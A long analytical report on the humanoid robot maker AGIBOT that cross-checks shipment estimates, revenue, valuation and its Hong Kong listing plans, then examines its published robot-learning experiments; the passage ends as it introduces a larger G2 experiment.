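Unitree counts a robot as a humanoid only if it has legs. The case for this rule is that balance and walking make up much of the difficulty of building these machines, and that factories used robot arms on wheeled bases long before the current boom. The argument for IDC's broader category is that a factory like Longcheer's is paying for arms, and legs would only add cost and the risk of a fall. Either rule would give a meaningful ranking if every maker followed it. Counterpoint includes AGIBOT's G series, so it accepts wheeled robots. AGIBOT has published its production by series, but the shipment estimates give only the company's total, apart from IDC's figure for full-size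 robots.

Makers also disagree about how large and autonomous a robot must be to count. UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 and ranked first in the world, according to Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). AGIBOT also claims first place, with 1,300. UBTECH's category covers robots taller than 160 cm and excludes toys and remote-controlled machines. AGIBOT's A2 is tall enough to qualify. For UBTECH to rank first under its own definition, more than 200 of AGIBOT's 1,300 robots would have to be toys or remote-controlled machines, most likely the latter. UBTECH may also have relied on a lower estimate of AGIBOT's sales.

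UBTECH's reported sales can also be used to check the research firms' estimates. Omdia estimated that UBTECH shipped 1,000 robots, Counterpoint just over 800, and IDC between 400 and 1,000. All three estimates were below the reported figure, Omdia's by about 7% and Counterpoint's by roughly a quarter.

### The first half of 2026

AGIBOT's position was stronger in 2026. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reported Smart Analytics Global's figures on 11 August, and Counterpoint published its own figures on 20 August.

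| | Smart Analytics Global | Counterpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGIBOT | 8,400 (44%) | 9,700 (43%) |
| Unitree | 5,900 (31%) | more than 7,000 (31%) |
| All makers | 19,100 | more than 22,000 |

Cheng (2026) reported in *Chinese humanoid robot makers hold 97% global shipments in H1* that AGIBOT had overtaken Unitree for the first time by Smart Analytics Global's count. Omdia, IDC and Counterpoint had already ranked AGIBOT first for 2025.

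Counterpoint's numbers are 15% to 19% higher than Smart Analytics Global's for AGIBOT, Unitree and the whole market, so the market shares hardly differ. According to a comparison in Forbes that Counterpoint quoted, both firms also list the same five leaders in the same order, with Galbot, UBTECH and Leju behind the top two. The gaps would probably vary more if the firms had different information about individual makers, so they may instead apply different rules about when a robot counts as shipped. IDC's estimate for AGIBOT, just over 8,600, is closer to Smart Analytics Global's.

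Counterpoint estimated UBTECH's share at 4.4%, which works out to about 985 robots. Eight days after Counterpoint published that share, UBTECH reported selling 921 full-size humanoids in the half-year, according to KrASIA. Counterpoint's estimate was therefore about 7% too high, or less if it includes smaller models. Its estimate for 2025 was much less accurate.

AGIBOT's lead over Unitree could again depend on counting wheeled robots. The wheeled G series made up 30% of the robots AGIBOT built between December 2025 and March 2026. If wheeled robots were also 30% of its shipments in the half-year, Smart Analytics Global's estimate of 8,400 would include about 5,900 legged robots, the same as the firm's estimate for Unitree. Counterpoint's 9,700 would include about 6,800, slightly fewer than its estimate for Unitree. AGIBOT's mix may have changed after March.

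Unitree's production figures also cast doubt on the size of that lead. Unitree had made about 18,000 two-legged humanoids by 12 August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date*. AGIBOT's milestones imply that it had made roughly 17,500 robots of all types by then. Each company had built around 11,000 of those robots since the start of the year, yet both research firms credit AGIBOT with about 40% more shipments than Unitree in the first half. Unitree may have let its stock grow, or built an unusually large share of its robots in July and August. The firms may also have undercounted Unitree's shipments, as Omdia did for 2025.

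### A Chinese count of more than 40,000

A much larger number came out at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026. The Beijing government's *2026 World Robot Conference Concludes* (2026) cites an industry report that put China's humanoid shipments at more than 40,000 in the first half of the year, or 97% of the world's. This implies a world total of over 41,000, about twice what the research firms estimated. AGIBOT's share would be under a quarter, even using Counterpoint's estimate that it shipped 9,700.

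The report can hardly have counted the same kind of machine as Counterpoint did, though the Beijing government's account of it doesn't define what was counted. Counterpoint's five leading makers, all Chinese, shipped about 19,400 humanoids between them, so other Chinese companies would have had to ship more than 20,000 to reach the report's total. Leju was fifth with 650, and if Counterpoint's ranking is right, no company below it shipped more than that. Even if each of the others had shipped as many as Leju, it would have taken at least 31 of them to make up the difference.

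The 40,000 may include four-legged robots. Smart Analytics Global's figures imply that about 36,600 of these shipped worldwide in 2025, or 18,300 in an average half-year. Adding them to the roughly 18,500 humanoids that the firm credits to Chinese makers for the first half of 2026 gives nearly 37,000, and modest growth in four-legged robots would bring the total to 40,000. Chinese customs data probably group the two types as well. They show exports of more than 10,000 "intelligent biomimetic robots" in the first half of 2026, according to China Daily, while Smart Analytics Global's estimate implies that fewer than 2,900 humanoids were sold outside China.

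The 40,000 may also include small educational or toy humanoids. UBTECH excludes toys from its own category, which suggests that some counts include them. Both explanations are guesses, and the report's title refers only to humanoids. Without a definition, the 40,000 can't be used to calculate AGIBOT's market share.

### Checking shipments against production

AGIBOT had made about 15,100 robots by the end of June 2026, allowing for two days of output after the 15,000th. If it shipped 5,168 of them in 2025, it could have shipped at most about 9,900 in the first half of 2026. If it had also shipped all of its first 1,000 robots before 2025, the maximum falls to about 8,900.

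The estimates from Smart Analytics Global and IDC are below both limits. With the lower limit, they imply that AGIBOT had between 350 and 550 unshipped robots, or six to ten days of production, which is a small stock but plausible for a company that builds to order. Counterpoint's estimate of 9,700 is about 800 above the lower limit. Even with the higher limit, it implies that only about 250 of all the robots AGIBOT had ever made were unshipped.

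AGIBOT may have shipped many of its first 1,000 robots in 2025, in which case the figure of 5,168 includes them. It planned to deliver at most 300 in its first round, which began in October 2024. If it shipped 300 in 2024, the maximum for the first half of 2026 is about 9,650, almost the same as Counterpoint's rounded figure. But shipping that many would have left AGIBOT with no stock and no robots of its own in laboratories or at its training centre.

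Counterpoint's figure is easier to explain if shipments include robots that AGIBOT sent to its own businesses. Counterpoint describes two that need robots. Sharebot rents them out, and Maniformer collects data for training AI. A robot sent from the factory to a rental fleet may be earning money, but no outside customer has bought it. The shipment figure could also include types of robot that the production total leaves out, such as four-legged models.

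Counterpoint's figure may not be independent either. AGIBOT later cited 9,700 shipments for the same half-year, so one of the two companies took the number from the other. If AGIBOT's production total is accurate, 8,400 to 8,600 is the safer range for its shipments, because the lower estimates require no special assumptions about early robots or internal transfers.

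## Revenue, prices and valuation

Revenue helps check the shipment estimates, because robots that AGIBOT transfers to its own businesses add no revenue until an outside customer pays. AGIBOT is privately owned and has not published accounts, so its revenue figures come from executives' speeches and press reports.

### Stated revenue and targets

| Period | Revenue in yuan | Kind of figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
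| 2023 | 300,000 | stated |
| 2024 | 60 million | stated |
| 2025 | 1.05 billion | stated |
| First half of 2026 | nearly 2 billion | stated |
| 2026 | 4 billion | reported expectation |
| 2027 | 10 billion | target |
| 2030 | more than 100 billion | target |

Deng Taihua announced the first three figures at AGIBOT's partner conference on 17 April 2026, as Hu (2026) reported in *China’s AgiBot Targets USD1.4 Billion of Revenue for 2027 on Ecosystem Push*. Hu rounded the 2025 figure to 1.1 billion, while Li Jiayi (2026) gave it as 1.05 billion in *从30万到10.5亿 智元创新启动上市*. Peng Zhihui announced the half-year figure in October, according to Gasgoo. AGIBOT took in almost twice as much in those six months as in all of 2025.

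The 4 billion figure for 2026 has a weaker source. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *機械人丨智元傳尋求估值1560億謀港上市* (2026) reported it alongside a story from the news site Sina Tech, and The Standard (2026) published the same number. It still looks achievable, because AGIBOT had about half of it by the end of June, and Unitree earned only about 45% of its 2025 revenue in the first half of that year. If AGIBOT's sales follow a similar pattern, it will end 2026 slightly above 4 billion.

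Deng's longer plan, which he calls "358", sets revenue targets for the company's third, fifth and eighth years. AGIBOT met the third-year target of 1 billion yuan. The targets for the fifth year, 2027, and the eighth, 2030, are 10 billion and 100 billion yuan. At roughly 200,000 yuan of revenue per robot, AGIBOT would have to ship 50,000 robots in 2027, about 2.4 times the annual rate at which it was building them in summer 2026, and half a million in 2030. It would need to ship fewer if it earned more from services, and more if prices fell. Cai Bingzhen, director of the Gaogong Robot Industry Research Institute, told Hu that the robots would have to become more stable and adaptable for AGIBOT to reach even the 2027 target, and that its supply chain would become much harder to manage.

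AGIBOT's public figures don't include the share of its revenue that comes from abroad. Its four-legged robot subsidiary, Kuotuo, aims for revenue of 10 billion yuan in 2030, with 35% from overseas, according to a STAR Market Daily interview with its chief operating officer, Qiu Heng. Smart Analytics Global estimates that all makers together sold fewer than 2,900 humanoids outside China in the first half of 2026. Even if AGIBOT had made all of them, its overseas sales would be only about a third of the 8,400 robots that the firm credits to it.

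### Losses

Deng said in April that AGIBOT "isn't in a hurry to pursue profitability" and that he expected its losses to keep narrowing, but he didn't say how large they were. He argued that designing a robot costs about the same however many the company sells. For example, a hypothetical development cost of 1 billion yuan would add 200,000 yuan to the cost of each robot if AGIBOT sold 5,000, and 50,000 yuan if it sold 20,000.

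The argument works only if each robot sells for more than it costs to build. Otherwise, selling more robots increases the loss. AGIBOT has not disclosed the figure that would settle this, its gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products.

AGIBOT has large costs besides manufacturing. About 70% of its staff work in research and development, according to Li. In April it promised to spend 2 billion yuan over five years on research, training and support for partner companies, an average of 400 million yuan a year, which is equal to 38% of its 2025 revenue. Peng said at the same conference that AGIBOT was "self-sustaining" and had no urgent need to raise money from private investors. Deng was expecting further losses, so Peng can't have meant that the company was profitable. Perhaps customers' payments covered most of its running costs, or it had plenty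 of cash left from earlier investors.

### Revenue per robot

Dividing stated revenue by estimated shipments gives a fairly steady result.

| Period | Shipments | Source of shipments | Revenue per robot in yuan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 5,168 | Omdia | 203,000 |
| First half of 2026 | 9,700 | Counterpoint | 206,000 |
| First half of 2026 | 8,600 | IDC | 233,000 |
| First half of 2026 | 8,400 | Smart Analytics Global | 238,000 |

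The results for 2026 are slightly too high, because revenue was "nearly" 2 billion. At late-2026 exchange rates, 200,000 yuan is about US$30,000.

This calculation also helps show how many of its first 1,000 robots AGIBOT sold before 2025, which the shipment estimates left open. At 200,000 yuan each, its 2024 revenue would correspond to 300 robots, the maximum it had planned to deliver in its first round. The match may be a coincidence, since early prices could have been quite different, but it suggests that AGIBOT did not sell most of the robots it built in 2024 until 2025.

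Revenue per robot doesn't show what AGIBOT charges for one, because its revenue can include software, maintenance, rentals, training data and robotic hands, and certainly includes machines that the humanoid estimates leave out. Kuotuo was aiming for revenue of 500 million yuan in 2026. If it earned half of that by June, AGIBOT's other revenue was about 1.75 billion yuan, or between 180,000 and 208,000 yuan per humanoid. AGIBOT also sells cleaning robots, and the AI news site Xinzhiyuan put total shipments of these at 10,000 by April, with more than 6,000 planned for 2026.

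It is a little odd that revenue per robot stayed steady. The share of half-size X robots in AGIBOT's output rose sharply over the winter, and small robots usually cost less, so revenue per robot should have fallen. The average price may have held up because AGIBOT also sold more of the industrial G series, but it is more likely that other income grew along with the number of robots. Some of that income might have come from Swancor, since Peng gave no breakdown of the half-year figure. If the figure includes Swancor's sales of materials, AGIBOT earned considerably less from robots than the table implies.

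### What customers pay

Published prices help little, because industrial customers usually negotiate one price for the robot, its software and its installation. The clearest list price in the group is for the Q1 and T1, the small consumer robots made by Swancor's PrimeBot business. *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* (Zhang Weilan, 2026) gives a starting price of 19,999 yuan for both. That is about a tenth of AGIBOT's revenue per robot, so PrimeBot's 10,000 machines would bring in about as much as 1,000 average AGIBOT robots. PrimeBot began delivering them on 1 October, too late to affect the half-year figures.

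Longcheer's order gives a rough price for the industrial G2. In October 2025 the company signed a framework order worth several hundred million yuan for nearly 1,000 robots, Xinzhiyuan reported. That suggests at least 200,000 yuan per robot, and possibly much more. But a framework order sets the terms for future purchases, and Longcheer may not have to buy the full number. The price may also cover adapting the robots to its production lines. Dingjiao One, a Chinese business outlet, described AGIBOT's prices as relatively high, which is consistent with the order, but gave no figure.

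### Customers who are also shareholders

Longcheer is a shareholder in AGIBOT as well as a customer. It invested in March 2025, in a funding round led by the internet company Tencent, according to Securities Times' *连融两轮，智元最新估值逾600亿元！*. It placed the order seven months later. The customer represented at the ceremony for the 15,000th robot therefore benefits if AGIBOT's value rises.

The retailer JD.com invested in AGIBOT in May 2025, and its logistics business has since used AGIBOT's heavy-duty G2 Max in a warehouse. Hu's *借壳传闻终结！智元从30万到10亿营收仅用三年，转身冲刺港股* (2026) gives both companies as examples of investors that use the robots. Shen Meng, an analyst at the investment firm Chanson & Co, told Hu that sales to shareholders break no rules but may lead investors to question a company's growth.

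Longcheer is a shareholder in AGIBOT, so its order is weaker evidence of demand than the same order from a company with no stake. It may still have good reasons to buy, since it has production lines that need staff, and a manufacturer might well invest in a supplier whose product it already wanted. There would be much less doubt if AGIBOT sold the robots at an ordinary price and Longcheer kept buying after they had worked for a few months.

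Hu also searched public tender records and found universities and state-owned companies among the buyers. The state companies' orders were mostly worth tens of millions of yuan each, and some were for collecting data to train robots. AGIBOT earns real revenue from the robots on these projects, but they are used to record movements that other robots may learn from. Tenders cover only part of AGIBOT's sales, since private companies can buy without a tender. The records therefore don't show what share of its revenue comes from universities, data centres, factories or shareholders.

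### The purchase of Swancor

In 2025 AGIBOT took over a listed company, Swancor, which makes specialist resins and trades on Shanghai's STAR Market, an exchange for technology companies. Under the plan in Swancor's *详式权益变动报告书* (2025), the official report on the change of ownership, two partnerships founded by AGIBOT and its senior staff would buy 29.99% of the shares at 7.78 yuan each. One of them would then offer all shareholders the same price for up to another 37%. Swancor's previous owner promised to sell 33.63% through that offer and to give up the votes attached to any shares it kept.

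The buyers ended up with 63.6% of the shares, according to Dingjiao One. That equals the first purchase plus the shares the previous owner had promised, so almost no other shareholders can have accepted the offer. At 7.78 yuan a share, the stake cost about 2 billion yuan, nearly twice AGIBOT's revenue for the year.

Many observers expected a backdoor listing, in which a private company moves its business into one that is already listed and avoids the usual application. AGIBOT denied this from the start, and it has not transferred its main robot business to Swancor. In early 2026 Swancor told investors that it remained independent and that Peng, who chairs its board, held no management post there and took no part in its research. Mao Wei, a lawyer quoted by Hu, thought this was meant to satisfy regulators, because Peng is also AGIBOT's chief technology officer and would blur the boundary between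 the companies if he ran research at both.

IFA Berlin's exhibitor page for the trade fair, *SWANCOR ADVANCED MATERIALS*, confirms that PrimeBot belongs to Swancor. Ngo (2026), in *Chinese firm unveils world’s smallest humanoid robot*, called PrimeBot a subsidiary of AGIBOT. That fairly describes who runs it, but the takeover report names Deng personally as Swancor's ultimate controller, and outside shareholders own more than a third of Swancor. PrimeBot is therefore part of the same group as AGIBOT but has partly different owners.

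Unlike AGIBOT, Swancor has to publish accounts. Its previous owner guaranteed that the materials business would make a net profit of at least 60 million yuan a year from 2025 to 2027. Auditors must exclude any new business when they check this, so Swancor has to report the results of its materials and robots separately. Investors may therefore learn whether Swancor's 19,999-yuan robots make money before they learn whether AGIBOT's G2 does.

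### The Hong Kong listing

AGIBOT began its own listing process in July 2026. Chan (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post on 22 July that AGIBOT had hired Citic Securities as a sponsor, one of the banks that examine a company before it lists. One of the newspaper's two sources also named China International Capital Corporation and Morgan Stanley. Two days later AGIBOT confirmed that the process had started, according to Caixin's *AgiBot Begins Hong Kong IPO Process as China’s Embodied-AI Startups Race* (2026).

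Hong Kong suits a company that is growing fast and losing money. A chapter of its listing rules lets specialist technology companies list without a profit if they have operated for at least three financial years. AGIBOT was founded in February 2023, so it could not have met that condition much before 2026. Shen told Hu that mainland exchanges set stricter requirements for revenue and profit.

Gasgoo's *AgiBot Launches Hong Kong IPO Process* (2026) mentioned market talk of a listing as early as August, but AGIBOT did not list then, and two new funding rounds have since pushed the date back. A company that takes private investment after applying to list in Hong Kong must normally wait 120 days before its shares can trade. The latest round closed shortly before 1 December, so if the rule applies, trading cannot start much before the end of March 2027. Zheng (2026), in *消息称：智元完成新一轮数十亿元融资，估值超600亿元*,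 also expected a delay into 2027.

No prospectus was public at the start of December. AGIBOT had not disclosed its filing date, its sponsors or the amount it wanted to raise, according to Phoenix's *智元完成数十亿元新一轮融资，最新估值超过600亿元* (2026). It may already have filed a first draft, which Hong Kong lets specialist technology companies submit confidentially.

### Conflicting valuations

In the last week of July 2026, published valuations of AGIBOT ranged from just over 20 billion yuan to about 135 billion. The lowest came from Caixin's Chinese report on the listing, which put the company at 15 billion yuan after its May 2025 funding round and above 20 billion by July 2026. Gasgoo reported that large investors were aiming for HK$40 billion to HK$50 billion, or 35 to 43 billion yuan. The Hong Kong Economic Journal and The Standard reported the highest figure, a goal of US$20 billion, which is three to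 four times the amount Gasgoo reported.

Chan traced the middle figure to a 2025 Reuters report, published before AGIBOT had announced any of its 2026 growth. (The Standard gives the same range in yuan instead of Hong Kong dollars, probably by mistake, which makes it about 15% higher.) The US$20 billion figure was more recent, but it came from unnamed sources and AGIBOT did not confirm it.

Later funding rounds are better evidence, because investors paid for shares at those prices. In October AGIBOT was close to raising 1 to 1.5 billion yuan at a valuation of about 50 billion, according to TechNode's *Robot maker AGIBOT nears new funding round at RMB 50 billion valuation* (2026). Eastmoney's *智元完成数十亿元新融资 估值超600亿元* (2026) later reported that the round had closed at 1.5 billion. By December AGIBOT had raised several billion more at a valuation above 60 billion yuan, or about US$9 billion, according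 to TechNode's *AgiBot reportedly raises billions of yuan at valuation above $9 billion* (2026). That is less than half of the US$20 billion reported in July. Unnamed investors or other insiders disclosed both rounds. AGIBOT declined to comment on the first and had not responded to Zheng about the second.

A private valuation applies the price of a small stake to the whole company. Investors who pay 1.5 billion yuan for 3% of a business value all of it at 50 billion, even though nobody has offered to buy the other 97% at that price. These investors often receive protections that ordinary shareholders lack, such as a right to be repaid first if the company fails, which make their shares worth more. The rise in AGIBOT's valuation from 15 billion to 60 billion yuan in about 18 months shows that investors expect much higher sales, but it is poor evidence of how well the robots work.

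The new funding also contrasts with Deng's statement at the April conference that raising money had become too easy and that the industry needed to calm down. AGIBOT itself announced no funding between August 2025 and September 2026, but its subsidiaries raised a lot of money. The rental company Sharebot closed its seventh round in November 2026, less than a year after its founding. The subsidiary that makes robotic hands raised nearly 1 billion yuan in June at a valuation of US$1 billion. Outside investors now own parts of these subsidiaries, so AGIBOT's shareholders will not receive all of the subsidiaries' future profits.

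### What Unitree's accounts add

Unitree listed in Shanghai on 19 August 2026. Its published accounts show how much remains unknown about AGIBOT.

| | Unitree | AGIBOT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue in 2025 | nearly 1.7 billion yuan | 1.05 billion yuan, unaudited |
| Revenue in the first half of 2026 | about 1.15 billion yuan | nearly 2 billion yuan, unaudited |
| Profit or loss in 2025 | profit of more than 600 million yuan | not disclosed |
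| Revenue from four-legged robots | 490 million yuan in nine months of 2025 | target only |
| Value in early December 2026 | 308 billion yuan on the stock market | more than 60 billion yuan in a private round |

Unitree's profit, as reported by Dingjiao One, is more than a third of the revenue given in Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). That is very high for a manufacturer, but Dingjiao One did not specify whether the profit figure leaves out one-off costs. The figures are still strong evidence that a company can make money from robots of this kind at current prices. AGIBOT may find it harder to do so, because Unitree makes most of its own motors and gearboxes and had a successful business in four-legged robots before it built a humanoid.

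Outsiders can estimate a price when a company publishes revenue for a single product line. Unitree sold 17,900 four-legged robots for 490 million yuan in the first nine months of 2025, or about 27,000 yuan each. If those sales continued at the same pace, they came to roughly 650 million yuan for the year, leaving about 1.05 billion in revenue from everything else, including humanoids. Unitree delivered about 5,500 humanoids in 2025 and recorded about 5,200 as sold, so average revenue per humanoid was at most about 191,000 yuan based on deliveries, or 202,000 based on recorded sales. AGIBOT's revenue per robot was about the same in 2025, but the company has not published the figures needed to exclude its other products.

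Li reported that the consultancy China Insights ranks AGIBOT as the world's largest "general AI robot" company by revenue for 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. By the same estimate, however, Unitree's total revenue in 2025 was about 60% higher than AGIBOT's. The ranking can be right for 2025 only if the consultancy left out a large part of Unitree's sales, most likely its four-legged robots. In the first half of 2026, AGIBOT's stated revenue was well above Unitree's, even with all of Unitree's sales counted.

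Unitree's results also suggest that humanoid prices are falling. Its revenue grew by 49% in the first half of 2026, while its humanoid shipments were about 2.1 times the half-year average for 2025. That comparison uses the 5,500 humanoids Unitree delivered in 2025 and Smart Analytics Global's estimate of 5,900 for the first half of 2026. Weaker sales of four-legged robots could explain part of the gap, but cheaper humanoids probably explain more. AGIBOT sells to many of the same universities and event organisers, so it would have trouble keeping its own prices up. That makes it more likely that a growing share of its revenue comes from something other than humanoids.

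Unitree's stock market valuation has been erratic. The offer price valued the company at about 60 billion yuan, close to AGIBOT's latest private valuation. Its value passed 440 billion on the first day of trading, according to Securities Times. It later fell to about 160 billion, then recovered to 308 billion. Unitree's accounts changed far less over those months, so even a public share price is an unreliable guide to a robot maker's business.

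A Chinese prospectus must also disclose gross margins, the largest customers and sales to related parties (companies or people with close ties to the business, such as major shareholders). AGIBOT has published none of these. Sales to related parties matter most in its case, because Longcheer and JD.com are both investors and users, and the December round added a car dealer, a medical equipment maker and other companies that could become customers. AGIBOT also trades with its own subsidiaries. If it sells a robot to Sharebot while it controls that company, group revenue excludes the sale and includes only the rent that outside customers pay. If new investors reduce AGIBOT's stake until it loses control, a sale to Sharebot counts as revenue even if nobody has rented the robot yet.

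## Published experiments on how the robots learn tasks

AGIBOT and its research partners have published experiments that measure how often a robot completes a task after a particular kind of training. This tests more directly whether a robot can do its job, which a customer's payment doesn't show. In the best results, robots succeeded more than 98% of the time, even on a task as long as packing a phone into its box, but only after practising that exact task for hours.

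### The G2's hardware

Each of the G2's two arms has seven joints. Six are enough to place a gripper at any position and angle within reach, and the seventh lets the elbow move around an obstacle. The arms also control the force they apply, which matters when fitting a part into a tight slot. An arm that controls only its position will keep pushing even if the part has caught on the edge.

Each arm ends in a gripper or a robotic hand. An AGIBOT announcement reprinted in Reeman's *AGIBOT WORLD 2026 Dataset Is Open-source To Accelerate Embodied AI Development* (2026) lists the Zhixing 90D gripper and AGIBOT's own OmniHand. AGIBOT has since released newer models. AGIBOT (2026) said in April that the OmniPicker 3 gripper has a force of 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kg, and a rated life of a million cycles. A robot that closed the gripper 3,000 times a shift would reach that limit after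 333 shifts. The OmniHand 3 Ultra-M, which AGIBOT (2026) announced in July, has 20 powered joints, weighs 630 grams and repeats a movement to within 0.2 mm.

The G2 also has touch sensors, an inertial sensor and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Its AI may use only some of its sensors. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues, 2026), the largest published experiment with G2s, used one camera in the head, one on each wrist, and the positions of the joints and grippers. The software shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels, far less detail than a phone photo has. The wrist cameras make up for some of the loss because they move close to the object.

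The robot can drive between workplaces on its wheeled base, and its body can rise, lower and tilt. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the robot worked at a table and their model controlled only its arms and grippers.

AGIBOT describes the onboard computer as a "high-performance domain controller", but its April and July releases don't give the computer's processing power or the standard G2's battery capacity. The heavier G2 Max has replaceable batteries and can charge itself. During Yu and colleagues' training runs, the AI ran in a data centre instead of on the robots. Each robot sent its images over a dedicated 30-gigabit connection, and the step that returned its commands usually took 200 to 250 milliseconds. The delay was tolerable because each reply contained a second of movement, but a factory that used the same arrangement would depend on its network connection.

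### From an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. AGIBOT released its first, Genie Operator-1 (GO-1), in March 2025. *AgiBot World Colosseo* (Team AgiBot-World, 2025) explains how GO-1 works. The team, from AGIBOT, Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Innovation Institute, used the G1, the G2's predecessor.

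GO-1 first takes in an image from the head camera, one from each wrist camera, and an instruction such as "Hang the T-shirt". A vision-language model with about two billion parameters processes them. The model had learned from pictures and text on the web, so it could link the word "T-shirt" to a piece of cloth before training on any robot data.

A second part, the latent planner, then predicts four code numbers, or tokens, that represent how the scene should change over the next moment. The tokens come from a separate network that the team trained on video, including footage of people doing everyday tasks. One half of that network compares two frames a short time apart and encodes the difference as four tokens from a fixed list. The other half predicts the later frame from the earlier frame and the tokens. Four tokens can't hold a whole picture, so the network learns to use them for what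 changed between the frames, mainly movement.

This intermediate plan lets AGIBOT train on much more data. A video of someone pouring water contains no motor positions, so a robot can't learn directly from it which commands to send. But the team can label the video with tokens and train the planner to predict them.

The last part, the action expert, uses the plan and the current positions of the robot's joints to produce joint commands. It starts with random numbers and corrects them in several steps until they form a plausible movement, a method known as diffusion. This produces 30 commands, or about one second of movement. The robot carries them out, takes new pictures and repeats the process.

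The team tested GO-1 on five tasks, including pouring water and folding shorts. The robot attempted each task 10 times in a familiar setting and 20 times with changes such as moved objects or added distractions. GO-1 scored 0.78 on average. A version without the planner scored 0.66, so the planner helped. RDT-1B, an earlier model from another research group, scored 0.46. The team had trained all three on AGIBOT's recordings, so GO-1 had no advantage in robot data.

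The 0.78 was an average score that gave partial credit for unfinished tasks, but Yicai Global's *China's AgiBot Debuts Embodied AI Model, Saying It Outperforms Rivals* reported it as a success rate of 78%. A robot that completed four-fifths of a task on every attempt would score 0.8 without ever finishing, so the share of complete successes was probably lower than 78%.

### Teleoperation and the recorded examples

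GO-1 learned commands for robot joints from recordings of people operating robots by remote control (teleoperation). AGIBOT ran about 100 G1 robots in a 4,000-square-metre building with copies of homes, shops, restaurants, offices and industrial workplaces.

Operators controlled the robot with one of two systems. The first uses a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers, and software converts the position of the operator's hand into joint angles for the robot's arm. Triggers close the gripper, and thumbsticks move the base and body. This system offers only a few preset gestures for a robotic hand, so the team used motion capture for finer work. The second system records the operator's joints, including the fingers, and maps them onto the robot. With either system, the robot stores its camera images and joint positions 30 times a second.

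The full dataset contains 1,001,552 recordings totaling 2,976 hours, or about 30 hours per robot. The average recording is therefore 10.7 seconds long. The team described a typical recording as lasting about 30 seconds, so it may have counted parts of longer recordings separately.

Recordings need checking because a model copies the operator's bad habits along with the useful movements. An early model paused for a long time before it began to move, and the team found that operators had often waited at the start of their recordings. The team cut out the idle frames and changed its instructions to operators. In another test, the team trained a model on 528 reviewer-approved recordings of table wiping, and it scored 0.59. When the team added 482 unchecked recordings, the score fell to 0.41. Reviewers deliberately kept some recordings, about 1% of the dataset, in which an operator makes a mistake,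 such as dropping something, and then recovers, because a robot also needs to learn how to recover.

The team also compared its dataset with Open X-Embodiment, a collection of recordings from many laboratories. RDT-1B scored 0.47 after training on Open X-Embodiment and 0.77 after training on AGIBOT's data. It scored 0.68 after training on an early AGIBOT release of only 236 hours, compared with about 2,000 hours in Open X-Embodiment. Careful recording probably explains part of the difference, but the tests also favoured AGIBOT's data because the team took the tasks from its own dataset and ran them on its own type of robot.

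The team's claim that performance rises predictably with more data has weaker support. It rests on a correlation of 0.97 across three dataset sizes, from 9,200 recordings to a million. With only three points, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in six.

Teleoperation is slow because an hour of recordings takes at least an hour of a person's time and an hour of a robot's. In April 2026 AGIBOT introduced MEgo, wearable or handheld equipment that records a person's movements without a robot. At its partner conference that month, the company forecast that a new data network could produce about ten million hours of recordings a year by the end of 2026, according to datayuan (2026), in *APC2026智元合作伙伴大会成功举行 共启具身智能生产力新时代*. That is more than 3,000 times the length of the 2025 dataset. But recordings made without a robot lack its joint positions and forces,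 so a robot may learn less from an hour of them than from an hour of teleoperation.

### Reinforcement learning on 16 robots

Training on a large dataset gives a model general ability, but usually not enough for a particular job. Post-training adapts the model to that job. The simplest method is to train it to copy more demonstrations of the job. In a second method, the robot tries the job while a person watches and takes over when it goes wrong, which provides examples of how to correct the robot's typical errors. In reinforcement learning, the robot learns from the results of its attempts, including the failures.

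In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve one model on eight tasks at once. The researchers, most of whom worked at AGIBOT, used 16 G1 robots. Four robots restocked grocery shelves and refrigerators in four different tasks. The other 12 worked in groups of three, brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail or packing shoes. The model first learned from old recordings of successes and failures. It then practised for four hours, collecting about 60 robot-hours of new experience, while people intervened when necessary.

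A successful attempt earned a reward of 1 and a failed one 0. Brewing tea takes three to five minutes and thousands of commands, so a single result at the end gives little information about which movements helped. The researchers therefore trained a second network, a critic, to estimate how likely a movement is to lead to success. Its training target for each set of commands was

target = r + γᴴ × V(next situation)

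where r is any reward received during those commands, H is the number of commands, and V is the estimated value of the situation they lead to. The discount factor γ is a number no greater than 1, which can make distant rewards count for less. Situations just before a success gain a high value first, and repeated training passes that value back to earlier steps. The robot's model then learns to prefer movements with a high estimate.

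The same situation can lead to success on one attempt and failure on another. A single average would hide a movement that works rarely but repeatably, so the researchers had the critic estimate a range of possible values, then chose a point within it, taking a more cautious one when the range was wide. On the four long tasks, the final score was 0.91 with this method, compared with 0.78 with a critic that estimated a single number.

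| Training | Four restocking tasks | Four long tasks | All eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| With human corrections | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP, an earlier reinforcement-learning method | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| New method, before live practice | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| New method, after live practice | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The 0.95 average combines two measures, although Wang and colleagues called it an average success rate of 95%. The restocking figures are the share of attempts that succeeded. On the long tasks, each step earned 1 point for a clean success, half a point for a small flaw or one retry, and nothing for a failure.

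Readers can't calculate from such a score how many pots of tea or shoeboxes the robots completed. A score of 0.91 could mean that every attempt succeeded with small flaws. But if every lost point came from a failed step, and failures were independent, the robot would complete a five-step task 62% of the time and an eight-step task 47% of the time. The improvement over demonstrations alone is still large, and the robots finished the long tasks about 24 seconds faster on average.

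### Ninety-six robots and a phone box

Yu and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about the G2 because it used G2 robots, counted only complete successes, and tested each trained model 120 times on two robots that had not been used in training. The researchers came from Tsinghua University, AGIBOT and the computing company Infinigence AI.

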